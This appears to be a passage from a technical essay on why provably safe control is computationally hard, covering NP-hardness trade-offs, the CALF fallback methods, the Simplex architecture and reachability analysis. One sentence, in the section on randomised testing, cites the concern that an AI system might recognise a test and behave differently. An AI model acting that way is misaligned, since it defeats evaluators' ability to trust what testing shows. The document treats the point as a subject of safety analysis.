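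The search is fast because it covers only two numbers. Wachi and colleagues prove that it finds nearly the best targets, but there may be a much better policy for the task that the trained network cannot produce with any targets. They say that guaranteeing both a nearly optimal policy and safety throughout learning and operation is an open problem.

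## What NP-hardness rules out and what it leaves open

Yaremenko and colleagues concluded that algorithms for provably safe policies are probably either inefficient or limited to some problems. A precise version of this can be proved for every family of control problems in which it is NP-hard to decide whether a safe policy exists. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for such a family has all four of these properties:

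- It is sound: every policy it returns is safe.
- It is complete: it returns a safe policy whenever one exists.
- It runs in polynomial time.
- It is general: it has the other three properties on every instance in the family.

Suppose an algorithm were sound and complete and ran in polynomial time on every instance. If it returned a policy, a safe policy would exist, because a sound algorithm returns only safe policies. If it reached its time limit without returning one, no safe policy would exist, because a complete algorithm would have found it. The algorithm would therefore answer an NP-hard question in polynomial time, which implies P = NP.

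The proof does not depend on how the algorithm works, so it applies to classical planning as much as to end-to-end learning. Engineers who build safety arguments by hand avoid the problem only because each argument covers one particular machine. The theorem covers decision processes with two or more budgets and nonlinear systems with many action components. It does not cover decision processes with a single budget or a list of unsafe states, where finding a safe policy is easy.

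### Giving up one property

The robot from the earlier example can take or skip forward moves of 3, 5, 8 and 9 metres and has to stop at an exact distance. A fast planner goes through the moves from longest to shortest and takes each one that does not overshoot. For a target of 14 metres, it takes 9 and 5 and succeeds. For 13 metres, it takes 9 and 3, stops at 12 and returns "don't know", although 5 + 8 would have worked. This planner is sound, fast and general, but incomplete.

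Trying all 16 selections would make the planner complete, but the number of selections doubles with every additional move. The engineer could instead require every move to be longer than all the shorter ones together, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres. The fast planner then always finds the right selection when there is one. It is sound, complete and fast, but only for this smaller family of problems.

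Giving up soundness does not help this robot. Suppose a fast planner returned a correct plan whenever one exists and a wrong plan otherwise. The robot could add up the moves in each plan and discard the wrong ones, which would make the planner sound. Giving up soundness helps only when policies are hard to check. For example, suppose a machine can run only the policy $u = -\nabla p(x)$, which keeps the state in the unit ball exactly when the quartic form $p$ is never negative. An algorithm that always returns this policy is complete, fast and general, but it is unsound because the policy is sometimes unsafe.

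For safety, incompleteness is usually the best of these options, since a "don't know" answer never leads to deploying an unsafe policy. Any exact solver becomes a sound polynomial-time algorithm if it answers "don't know" when it reaches a time limit. But soundness alone is not very useful, because an algorithm that always answers "don't know" is also sound. An incomplete method's usefulness depends on how many of the instances that matter it can solve.

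*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a similar trade-off, in which no verifier of an AI system's alignment can be sound, complete and polynomial-time at once. One of its two proofs relies on the hardness of verifying neural networks. The other assumes that the verifier can only test the system on finitely many inputs, so the verifier cannot distinguish systems that differ only on untested inputs. This assumption is reasonable for an outsider who can only query the system, but not for a verifier that can read the network's weights. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Finitely many tests may fail to distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a verifier that can read $\theta$ can compare it with 0.05 directly.

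### Starting from a safe policy

If the engineer already has a safe policy, an algorithm can just return it. This trivial algorithm is sound, complete, fast and general, so the theorem no longer applies. Yaremenko and colleagues study a version of this situation, in which they assume a policy known to reach the goal and ask how to improve it from data without losing that property. In one of their examples, a robot that always keeps its weight above its feet walks reliably but slowly, while jumping or sprinting would be more efficient. Because they assume such a policy, the hardness argument in their introduction does not apply to the guarantee they prove for their own method.

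Finding the best safe policy can still be hard. With a single budget, doing no jobs is always safe, but choosing the best jobs is a knapsack problem. Even finding a safe policy that improves on a known one can be NP-hard. Suppose the robot can safely stay where it is and earn nothing, or set off and earn a reward of 1. If it sets off, it must stop at exactly 14 metres. It can safely do better than staying only if some of the moves add up to 14, so deciding whether it can is as hard as subset sum. The same construction works for any hard feasibility problem.

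Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that it will improve a safe policy whenever an improvement exists. But a method can guarantee that it will never make the policy unsafe, which is the more important requirement. The theorem also assumes that the starting policy is safe, which someone has to establish. This may be easy for a slow walking gait and very hard for a large neural network.

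### Typical instances and practical solvers

NP-hardness is about the worst case, and real systems may be easier. Blondel and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast on average although some instances take it exponential time. They add that it is often difficult to say what "on average" should mean. The systems engineers build are not random samples from a known distribution, so a theorem about random instances may not apply to them.

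The objection is still right about practice, since branch and bound solves many large NP-hard problems. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, uses "Optiland" on the blog Computational Complexity to mean a world that has most of the practical benefits of P = NP without P = NP being true. He thinks AI and other advances in computing have brought us there. Designers can also avoid difficult instances, as Wu and colleagues did when they trained policies to be easy to verify. None of this contradicts the theorem, because a solver that returns "don't know" when it runs out of time is an incomplete algorithm, even if it rarely does so.

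Rare failures still matter if the solver has to run while the machine is moving. Suppose a robot plans ten times per second and the solver runs out of time on one instance in a million. The solver then fails about once every 28 hours of driving, and the robot needs something safe to do when that happens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe, and therefore recommends a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine into a safe state. With such a backup, a solver timeout reduces performance but not safety.

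### Fixed dimension

The TurtleBot has three state variables and two action components, and these numbers will not grow. Many hardness proofs need a growing dimension, and fixing it can make a problem easy. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite an algorithm that decides whether $m$ polynomial constraints of degree at most $d$ in $n$ unknowns have a solution. It takes

$$m^{n+1} d^{O(n)}$$

arithmetic operations, where $O(n)$ stands for at most a constant times $n$. For fixed $n$, this is polynomial in $m$ and $d$.

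But the number of unknowns grows with the length of the plan. Consider a robot that chooses its velocity in the plane at each step and has to avoid ten discs. A one-step plan has two unknowns and ten constraints, so the factor $m^{n+1}$ is 1,000. A 50-step plan has 100 unknowns and 500 constraints, and the factor is about $10^{272}$. Dynamic programming on a grid of states avoids this growth because its work is only proportional to the number of steps, but a proof of safety has to account for the grid's rounding errors. The problem can also be NP-hard even with a single state variable, as in the subset-sum drive.

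An experiment by Agarwal illustrates how much easier verification can be in low dimension. The network has two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs, and its output should be at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval arithmetic proved this for a smaller square with 49 per cent of the area, but was inconclusive at 64 per cent and above. An exact verifier could settle the question for the full square with at most 529 small linear programs, because each ReLU switches on or off along a line, 32 lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each region. Agarwal presents the failure on the full square as a consequence of the impossibility theorem, but either the interval bounds were too loose or the property was false somewhere in the square. The second explanation is possible because the trained network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points.

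For policies that act on camera images, the relevant dimension may be the number of pixels. Fixing it at 150,000 makes the problem polynomial only in a formal sense.

### Approximation and small tolerances

Engineers rarely need the exact optimum, and every physical machine has tolerances. Approximating the reward does not affect safety if the method satisfies the constraints exactly, as McMahan's approximation scheme for a single budget does. Relaxing the constraints can affect safety, because even a small violation may be harmful. When the number of budgets can grow, the problem remains hard even with relaxed constraints.

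Some safety margins are also hard to approximate. Suppose the entries of a matrix that describes a stable system are uncertain by up to $j$ times some given amounts. The radius of stability is the smallest $j$ at which the matrix can become singular, which means that one of its eigenvalues can reach zero. For the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with an error of up to $j$ in every entry, the determinant can fall to $(1-j)^2 - j^2 = 1 - 2j$, so the radius is ½. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that the radius has no polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. In other words, there is some relative error that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every matrix. An engineer can still use a lower bound on the radius, which is safe but may be too cautious.

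The closest vector problem is an even stronger example. Suppose a machine has $n$ settings, and each of several fixed adjustments changes many of them at once. The operator can apply each adjustment any whole number of times, in either direction, and wants to get as close as possible to a target. Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model proved this problem hard to approximate within a polynomial factor. An algorithm therefore cannot always be fast, even if it is allowed to miss the target by many times the smallest possible distance.

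### Randomness

Blondel and Tsitsiklis also list randomised algorithms among the methods for coping with NP-hardness. But a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard family would imply NP = RP if it never returned an unsafe policy and found a safe one with probability at least ½ whenever one existed. Running such an algorithm 20 times would reduce the chance of missing a safe policy to about one in a million. Most complexity theorists also believe that NP ≠ RP, although this is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

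Randomness helps more if the guarantee becomes probabilistic. By the same calculation as for accident-free runs in offline data, 2,995 tests from random starts without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails from fewer than 0.1 per cent of its starting states. The number of tests is the same for 3 state variables as for 3,000, so this approach avoids the difficulty of high dimension. But safety is no longer a hard constraint, because the policy may fail from up to 0.1 per cent of the starts.

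Whether this is acceptable depends on what causes the dangerous states. A random fault may be unlikely to produce them, but an adversary would look for them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this concern about testing in general, and add that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently. Agarwal classifies most current methods of evaluating AI systems, including benchmarks and testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, as statistical assurance of this kind.

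### Computing everything in advance

An engineer may be willing to spend months on a computation that runs only once, before deployment. This works if the problem is fixed and moderately small. At a billion operations per second, a search with $2^{60}$ operations takes 36 years on one processor but is feasible on many. A search with $2^{80}$ operations takes 38 million years, so 20 more yes-or-no choices can make the computation infeasible.

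Advance computation helps less if the machine will encounter new instances, such as unmapped rooms. A table with a plan for every possible room would be exponentially large. Training a neural network is a way to compress such a table into a limited number of weights. Suppose that, for every instance size $n$, a network of size polynomial in $n$ could produce a safe plan for every instance of that size that has one. If plans are easy to check, as they are for processes with many budgets, these networks would give polynomial-size circuits for every problem in NP.

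Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if polynomial-size circuits could solve NP-complete problems, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists consider this very unlikely. If they are right, the limitation applies to the trained network itself, so even unlimited training could not remove it from an end-to-end policy. This is a stronger form of the 2024 claim.

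Dalrymple and colleagues hope to spread the effort of verification over time in another way. They expect that verifying each new AI system could take much less effort once researchers have written good specifications and developed scalable verification methods. That would save human work, but the computation for each new system may still be hard.

### Why nonconvexity does not prove hardness

Some nonconvex problems have polynomial-time algorithms, so nonconvexity alone does not imply NP-hardness. Many papers nevertheless make this inference. For example, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) is about finding a policy with parameters $\theta$ that maximises expected reward while keeping several expected costs within limits. It states that these functions of $\theta$ are "in general non-convex,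 and this makes solving" the problem NP-hard.

Decision processes with limits on expected cost are a counterexample. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability $p$ and, once there, opens a door with probability $q$. It earns 1 for entering and 1 more for opening the door. Opening the door is risky, so the overall probability of doing so must be at most 0.3. The task is to maximise $p + pq$ subject to $pq \le 0.3$. The pairs $(1, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 1)$ both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint $(0.65, 0.65)$ gives $pq = 0.4225$, which exceeds the limit, so the problem is not convex in $p$ and $q$.

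Now let $x = p$ be the probability of entering and $y = pq$ the probability of opening the door. The task becomes

$$\max \; x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \le 0.3, \quad 0 \le y \le x \le 1.$$

This is a linear program. Its solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0.3$, so the robot should always enter and should open the door with probability 0.3. The linear program for finite decision processes uses the same change of variables. The same problem can thus be nonconvex in one formulation and convex in another, but whether it is NP-hard does not depend on how it is written.

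The conclusion of Mestres and colleagues is nevertheless correct for their general problem, because they allow continuous actions and many kinds of policy. The proof uses a case in which only the first action matters and the policy chooses the action $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size. If the reward and costs are quadratic functions of the action, their expected values are the same quadratic functions of $\theta$ plus constants. Adjusting for the constants turns any QCQP into an instance of the problem, which is the kind of reduction a hardness claim needs.

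Mestres and colleagues respond to the difficulty by searching for KKT points instead of the global optimum. These points satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the best policies. Each update of their algorithm solves a *convex* QCQP, which takes polynomial time. With enough data, the updates keep the expected costs within their limits with any chosen probability.

### Complexity in the debate about provably safe AI

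Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier, which has to show that the AI meets the specification according to the model. They treat computation as a practical difficulty and do not base their discussion on NP-hardness. For example, they expect "immense computational complexity" if the world model has to follow from the laws of physics, and suggest building it from approximate modules.

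Several proposals in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" implicitly accept the trade-off. If the verifier finds no proof, it may provide a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation continues. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. A level 8 verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has not yet covered. Lower levels include methods that would eventually cover every input but do not show how much they have covered so far. If these methods are stopped early, their answers are not sound guarantees.

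They also propose approving an AI system only for a limited period and verifying it again before the period ends. Shorter periods make verification easier, but the system must be able to reach a safe state at the end of each one. For example, a cart that is safe for the next second may already be moving too fast to stop before the wall.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting a program from a neural network and verifying the program, which avoids the problem of verifying an arbitrary network. In a toy example, researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn it into a Python program, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. The method works only when someone can extract a program that is simple enough to verify.

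Critics disagree about how serious the obstacles are. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour through software and rules has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone rules out only a fast verifier that always gives the correct answer. A fast verifier could still approve only the systems for which it finds a proof. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and sees value in trying several approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

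A more basic difficulty is that a proof covers only the model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand. A faster verifier would not improve these figures, so the difficulty would remain even if P = NP.

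### The status of P ≠ NP

The trade-off depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Two other well-known hardness assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents new algorithms for two problems, based on a discovery by Anthropic's AI model Claude. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of $n$ places. The standard algorithms take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could lower these exponents. The new algorithms reduce them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted the corresponding conjecture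 for sums of any fixed odd number $k$ of terms.

These results have little bearing on P ≠ NP, because all of these problems already had polynomial-time algorithms. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the $n^2$ running time by less than 2 per cent, ignoring constant factors. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in $n^k$ steps for any fixed $k$, even 100. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also name satisfiability as a problem that their method does not speed up. OpenAI later refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which does concern satisfiability, but P ≠ NP could still hold because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than every polynomial, such as one that takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps.

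Many researchers believed the refuted conjectures because decades of work had produced no better algorithm. Belief in P ≠ NP also rests partly on failed attempts, so the refutations weaken this kind of evidence. Still, a change of less than a thousandth in an exponent is a much smaller surprise than P = NP would be. According to Computational Complexity, tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would solve them all.

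A proof that settles P versus NP in either direction does not seem close. Fortnow wrote in June 2026 that there was no viable approach and that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. In December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he again advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents work on the problem and the proof checker Lean tests every claim. After about twenty hours the agents had proved 457 lemmas, but Maier sees no sign that they had brought an answer closer.

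## Guarantees inherited from a fallback controller

Yaremenko and colleagues improve a known goal-reaching policy with an algorithm called Critic as Lyapunov Function (CALF), which uses the known policy as its fallback. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for deterministic systems, and the TurtleBot paper extends it to random ones.

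Switching between two controllers can fail even if each works alone. Suppose the state is a pair $(a, b)$. One controller moves it to $(2b, 0)$ and the other to $(0, 2a)$. Either one alone brings every state to the origin in two steps, but alternating between them takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, then $(4, 0)$, then $(0, 8)$, and so on. Osinenko and colleagues warn that arbitrary switching gives no guarantee in general, so CALF limits how often the learner can act.

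### How CALF divides control

The critic is a function $\hat Q^w(s, a)$ with adjustable weights $w$ that estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. CALF remembers the critic's value at the last accepted update, $\hat Q^\dagger$, and does the following at each time step:

1. It observes the new state $s_t$.
2. It chooses the action $a_t$ with the lowest estimated cost.
3. It looks for new weights that fit the observed costs and satisfy

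$$\hat Q^w(s_t, a_t) \le \hat Q^\dagger - \bar\nu, \qquad C_{\text{low}}\|s_t\|^2 \le \hat Q^w(s_t, a_t) \le C_{\text{up}}\|s_t\|^2.$$

4. If it finds such weights, it accepts the update and the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise it keeps the old weights and the fallback chooses the action.

Here $\|s_t\|$ is the distance from the goal, which lies at the origin, and $\bar\nu$ is a fixed positive number. The critic must therefore fall by at least $\bar\nu$ at each accepted update and stay between two bounds that shrink as the system approaches the goal.

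A true Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, but CALF checks the decrease only at the current state and action, and switches to the fallback when the check fails. In the TurtleBot experiment, the critic is linear in its three weights, so the constraints in step 3 are also linear, and fitting the weights by least squares is an easy convex program. With a neural network critic, the search might miss suitable weights, but the only consequence would be that the fallback acts more often.

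### Why the guarantee carries over

Each accepted update lowers $\hat Q^\dagger$ by at least $\bar\nu$, and the lower bound keeps $\hat Q^\dagger$ from becoming negative, so CALF can accept at most $\hat Q_0^\dagger / \bar\nu$ updates, where $\hat Q_0^\dagger$ is the starting value. The formula in the paper is smaller by one, which makes no practical difference. After the last accepted update, the fallback chooses every action.

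By the theorem, if the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least $1 - \eta$ from every state, then CALF does too. In the proof for random systems, Yaremenko and colleagues condition on the time of the last accepted update, but this time depends on future events, so the fallback's guarantee does not directly apply.

Malaniya and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2026 proof for a related method by considering a fixed time $k$. If the fallback acted alone from the state at time $k$, it would fail with probability at most $\eta$. So the probability that it does act alone from then on and fails is also at most $\eta$. As $k$ grows, the probability that the fallback acts alone from time $k$ onwards approaches 1, so the total probability of failure is at most $\eta$.

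The assumption is strong because it covers every state. If a robot can fall on its back and the fallback cannot right it, the assumption is false for every $\eta$ below 1. If the fallback depends only on the current state and has at least some fixed positive chance of success from every state, then by Lévy's zero-one law it succeeds with probability 1. The guarantee therefore needs a fallback that is certain to reach the goal eventually, wherever the learner has taken the system.

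### Two hundred thousand updates in five hundred steps

The TurtleBot starts at $(-1, -1, 0)$, so $\|s_0\|^2 = 2$. With the paper's coefficients of 0.1 and 1,000, the critic's first value must be between 0.2 and 2,000. Each accepted update must lower the value by at least $10^{-6}$, so the maximum number of updates CALF can accept is between 200,000 and 2 billion, depending on the first value. An episode lasts 50 seconds and has only 500 steps.

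The paper also lists a maximum decrease of 0.1. If CALF required this much every time, the limit would be between 2 and 20,000 updates, and it would still be above 500 unless the critic started below 50.

With the smaller decrease, the theorem allows the robot to miss the goal in every episode. Suppose the critic starts at its lowest permitted value, 0.2, and the robot drives two centimetres straight ahead and then stands still. The lower bound at the robot's new position is about 0.196, so the critic's value can still fall more than 3,900 times, by a millionth each time, before reaching it. Every check in the episode could succeed, so the fallback would never act.

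For deterministic systems, Osinenko and colleagues bound the time to reach the goal by the number of accepted updates times the longest time the fallback needs. If that time is ten seconds, the bound is between 23 days and about 630 years. A larger $\bar\nu$ would shorten the worst case but leave the learner less freedom.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the robot eventually reaches the goal. Under the 2024 definition, the robot only has to come arbitrarily close to the goal again and again, and it may move away in between.

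### The TurtleBot experiment

Yaremenko and colleagues compared CALF with the fallback alone, the learning algorithm PPO, a modified version of the learning algorithm SARSA, and model predictive control (MPC). Modified SARSA resembles CALF without the fallback, and unmodified SARSA never succeeded. They pretrained PPO and modified SARSA to start at about the fallback's level of performance. They then trained the learning algorithms for at least 40 episodes with each of 20 random seeds and reproduced the best runs on the real robot.

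CALF reached the goal in 100 per cent of episodes, PPO in at most 30 per cent and modified SARSA in about 50 per cent. MPC, which used a model of the robot to plan ten steps ahead, was nearly optimal. CALF's cost was close to MPC's, though CALF used no model. The learning curves for cost show the median of the best quarter of episodes, so they reflect good runs rather than typical ones.

Yaremenko and colleagues call CALF's success rate expected, but it is an experimental result that their theorem does not imply for episodes of 500 steps. CALF could also use the fallback during every episode, while PPO and modified SARSA could not. The comparison therefore shows that access to a working controller helps, but not how much the critic's test adds. The description is also incomplete, because the critic listed in the published settings, $w_1x + w_2y + w_3\vartheta$, does not include the action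 and so cannot by itself rank the actions in step 2.

In an earlier simulator study with 25 seeds, Osinenko and colleagues found that CALF had a lower cost than MPC with a ten-step horizon. MPC with a 15-step horizon did best, but they doubted it was practical in real time. The fallback did not account for the high-cost area, while CALF's best runs all went around it.

Unlike safety filters, CALF lets the robot explore every action, which Yaremenko and colleagues count as an advantage. This is reasonable if the hazard is rough ground that only slows the robot, but if the disc were a stairwell, the robot could fall into it while exploring.

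### CALF-Wrapper

CALF learns while the robot is operating. CALF-Wrapper, which Malaniya and colleagues presented in a preprint in May 2025, instead takes a policy that has already finished training and decides at each step whether to use it. It needs the policy's critic, which here estimates future reward $\hat v(s)$, so higher values are better. The wrapper stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, initially the critic's value at the start, and applies this rule:

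- If $\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu$, the learned policy acts and $\hat v(s_t)$ becomes the new reference value.
- Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with probability $p\lambda^t$, where $0 \le p \le 1$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$.
- In all other cases, the fallback acts.

If the critic is bounded above, it can exceed the reference value by $\nu$ only finitely many times. The probabilities $p\lambda^t$ sum to $p/(1-\lambda)$, so the number of random selections is also finite with probability 1. The fallback therefore eventually acts alone, as in CALF.

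In the preprint, Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks, with 30 trials per setting. They used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which allows up to 10,000 random selections on average, but the evaluation episodes had at most 1,000 steps. With $p = 0$, the wrapper reached the goal in every trial. With $p = 0.5$ or $0.95$, it sometimes failed when the learned policy was early or midway through training. They attribute these failures to episodes shorter than the theorem requires.

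The November 2026 article tests four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. A pendulum must balance upright, a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, an underwater vehicle must reach an opening at the surface near a contaminated zone, and a robot can collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. Malaniya and colleagues also have the fallback act whenever the system is in the goal set. They recommend a setting called Guarded, in which random selection alone would give the learned policy about 10 per cent of the steps. The table shows average rewards under Guarded for weak, intermediate and well-trained policies.

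| Task | Fallback alone | Guarded, weak policy | Guarded, intermediate policy | Guarded, well-trained policy | Intermediate policy alone: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −376 | −258 | −203 | 0% |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −614 | −464 | −481 | 90% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −1,889 | −1,293 | −498 | 1% |
| Treasure robot | −30 | −116 | −8 | 33 | 3% |

Guarded reached the goal in all 1,200 trials. With a well-trained policy, it also earned more reward than the fallback in every task. But with a weak policy, the underwater vehicle's result was almost three times as bad as the fallback's, so the guarantee of reaching the goal does not extend to the reward.

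The theorem guarantees that the treasure robot will eventually reach its goal under both Guarded and a more permissive setting, but not within any single episode. With the well-trained policy, the robot earned 34.0 on average under the more permissive setting, slightly more than under Guarded, but reached its goal in only 6 per cent of trials.

Malaniya and colleagues also added random noise to the critic. With $p = 0$, the wrapper reached the goal in every trial even when the noise was 200 times the threshold $\nu$, though the underwater vehicle's reward fell to about the fallback's level. This is consistent with the proof, which does not require the critic to be accurate. The method's whole computation took less than 0.3 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor.

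### Bounds on the time to reach the goal

The preprint also bounds the time to reach the goal. It assumes that the fallback stays within a given distance bound with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ each time it starts, and claims the same probability for the whole run. But the learned policy may interrupt the fallback many times, and the fallback could fail after each new start. With 20 independent starts and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of at least one failure can be about 18 per cent.

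The 2026 article replaces this argument with one that counts the starts. It assumes a bound $\beta(\delta, \ell)$ on the expected distance from the goal after the fallback has acted for $\ell$ steps from a distance of at most $\delta$. If the critic's test can select the learned policy at most $\tau$ times, the probability of coming within distance $d^*$ of the goal in $(\tau + t + 1)\ell$ steps is at least

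$$\mathcal P(t) - C\,\frac{\beta(\delta, \ell)}{d^*}.$$

Here $\mathcal P(t)$ is a lower bound on the probability that no random selection occurs from time $t$ onwards, and $C$ bounds the expected number of times the fallback starts. If none occurs from time $t$ onwards, the learned policy acts at most $\tau + t$ times. These actions split the fallback's actions into at most $\tau + t + 1$ stretches, so at least one stretch lasts $\ell$ steps or more. The second term limits the chance that the fallback is still too far away after such a stretch.

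For the pendulum, $\nu$ is about 0.0155. If the critic's values range from −100 to 0, $\tau$ is 6,450. With $t = \ell = 100$, the bound applies after 655,100 steps, about nine hours, but an episode lasts ten seconds. Calculating $\tau$ also requires finding the critic's minimum over a region, which is a neural network verification problem. Malaniya and colleagues suggest the verifier α,β-CROWN for this but did not need these quantities for their experiments.

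The critic usually stops improving long before it reaches such limits. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), which studies a closely related switching rule, explains that the critic then no longer selects the learning policy at every step, so the fallback can correct its mistakes. This may explain why the experiments succeed much sooner than the theorems require.

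### Reaching a goal without avoiding harm

Malaniya and colleagues state that their wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations, and that neither their theorems nor their experiments establish collision avoidance. In the underwater task, the fallback heads straight for the opening at the surface. In the article's sample run it passes through the contaminated zone, as would a wrapper that inherited its behaviour perfectly.

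Reaching the goal is sometimes part of safety, as when an aircraft must reach a runway before its fuel runs out. A guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite time does not ensure that the aircraft meets this deadline.

### The cost of assuming a fallback

CALF needs a fallback controller, which someone has to derive. Yaremenko and colleagues nevertheless present the method as free of the limitations of earlier ones, which need a known Lyapunov function, a derivation by hand, later verification or extra assumptions. For the TurtleBot, they used a control law from a 1995 paper by Astolfi on robots that cannot move sideways, so the guarantee depends on earlier control theory even in this small example. Such robots are difficult to control because, as Brockett proved in 1983, no continuous rule based only on the current state can stabilise them at a point.

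The derivation may also not apply to the real robot. At the start, the fallback commands a speed of about 0.28 metres per second, but the TurtleBot's limit is 0.22. The robot may still reach the goal, but the proof does not establish this because its equations have no speed limit.

Some systems have no suitable fallback. One example is $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$ with actions between −1 and 1. From $x = 2$, the best action leads to 3, and from 3 the best action leads to 5, so no policy can bring the system back. The theorem requires bounded actions and a fallback that works from every state, so it cannot apply here if the state can be any real number.

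Finding a fallback can be computationally hard even when one exists, as the results on output feedback show, and checking a proposed one can be hard too. With CALF, the engineer has to do both, so it is most useful when a fallback is easy to find but performs poorly. One example is a linear system whose full state can be observed and whose true objective is complicated.

### The Simplex architecture

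Engineers combined trusted and untrusted controllers long before CALF. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, and according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. It has a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller without guarantees, and a monitor that decides which one acts. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) attributes Simplex's popularity in autonomous systems to the difficulty of building provably safe learned controllers.

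A Simplex monitor predicts where an action leads, whereas CALF-Wrapper compares only critic values. The cart from the earlier example rolls towards a wall and can change its speed by 1 at each step. At distance 6 and speed 3, the learned controller may try to keep the speed constant, which would lead to distance 3 and speed 3, where it is too late to brake. A Simplex monitor predicts this and brakes at once, which leads to distance 4 and speed 2. CALF-Wrapper would let the learned controller continue if the critic value had risen enough.

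Simplex can therefore enforce a hard constraint at every step, and its fallback has to work only in a known region. But the engineer must establish that region, find a way to predict when the system is about to leave it, and design a separate switching rule for each system. The certified region also limits performance, because the monitor must override the learned controller near the region's edge even if there is no real danger.

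*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this limit for mobile robots by using several safe controllers and constructing their safe regions while the robot runs. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

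## Guarantees from safe sets and corrected actions

A Simplex monitor has to identify the states from which its fallback can still keep the system safe. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall, drives towards it at $v$ metres per second, and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. At 4 metres per second, that is 4 metres, so a car 3 metres away will hit the wall even if it brakes fully. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a similar braking problem to separate the states that satisfy the constraints now from those from which a given policy will always satisfy them.

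The states with $d \ge v^2/4$ form an invariant set, because a car that brakes fully from any of them stays in the set. A controller that knows such a set needs only one check per action to stay in it, but finding the set is difficult.

### Safe sets on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest invariant set. Let $h(x)$ be a function that is nonnegative exactly when state $x$ satisfies the constraints, such as the distance to the wall. The method gives each state a value $V(x)$, which is the lowest $h$ along the future path if the controller acts as well as possible. For the car, $V = d - v^2/4$, the distance left after full braking, and the doomed states are those with $V < 0$. If action $u$ leads from $x$ to $F(x,u)$, one starts with $V_0 = h$ and repeats

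$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\left(h(x),\; \max_u V_k(F(x,u))\right).$$

This resembles the deletion algorithm for finite decision processes, but it also records the margin by which each state is safe. In continuous time the repetition becomes a partial differential equation, which computers solve on a grid of states. The engineer must know the dynamics, the action limits and a bound on any disturbance, but doesn't need a candidate controller.

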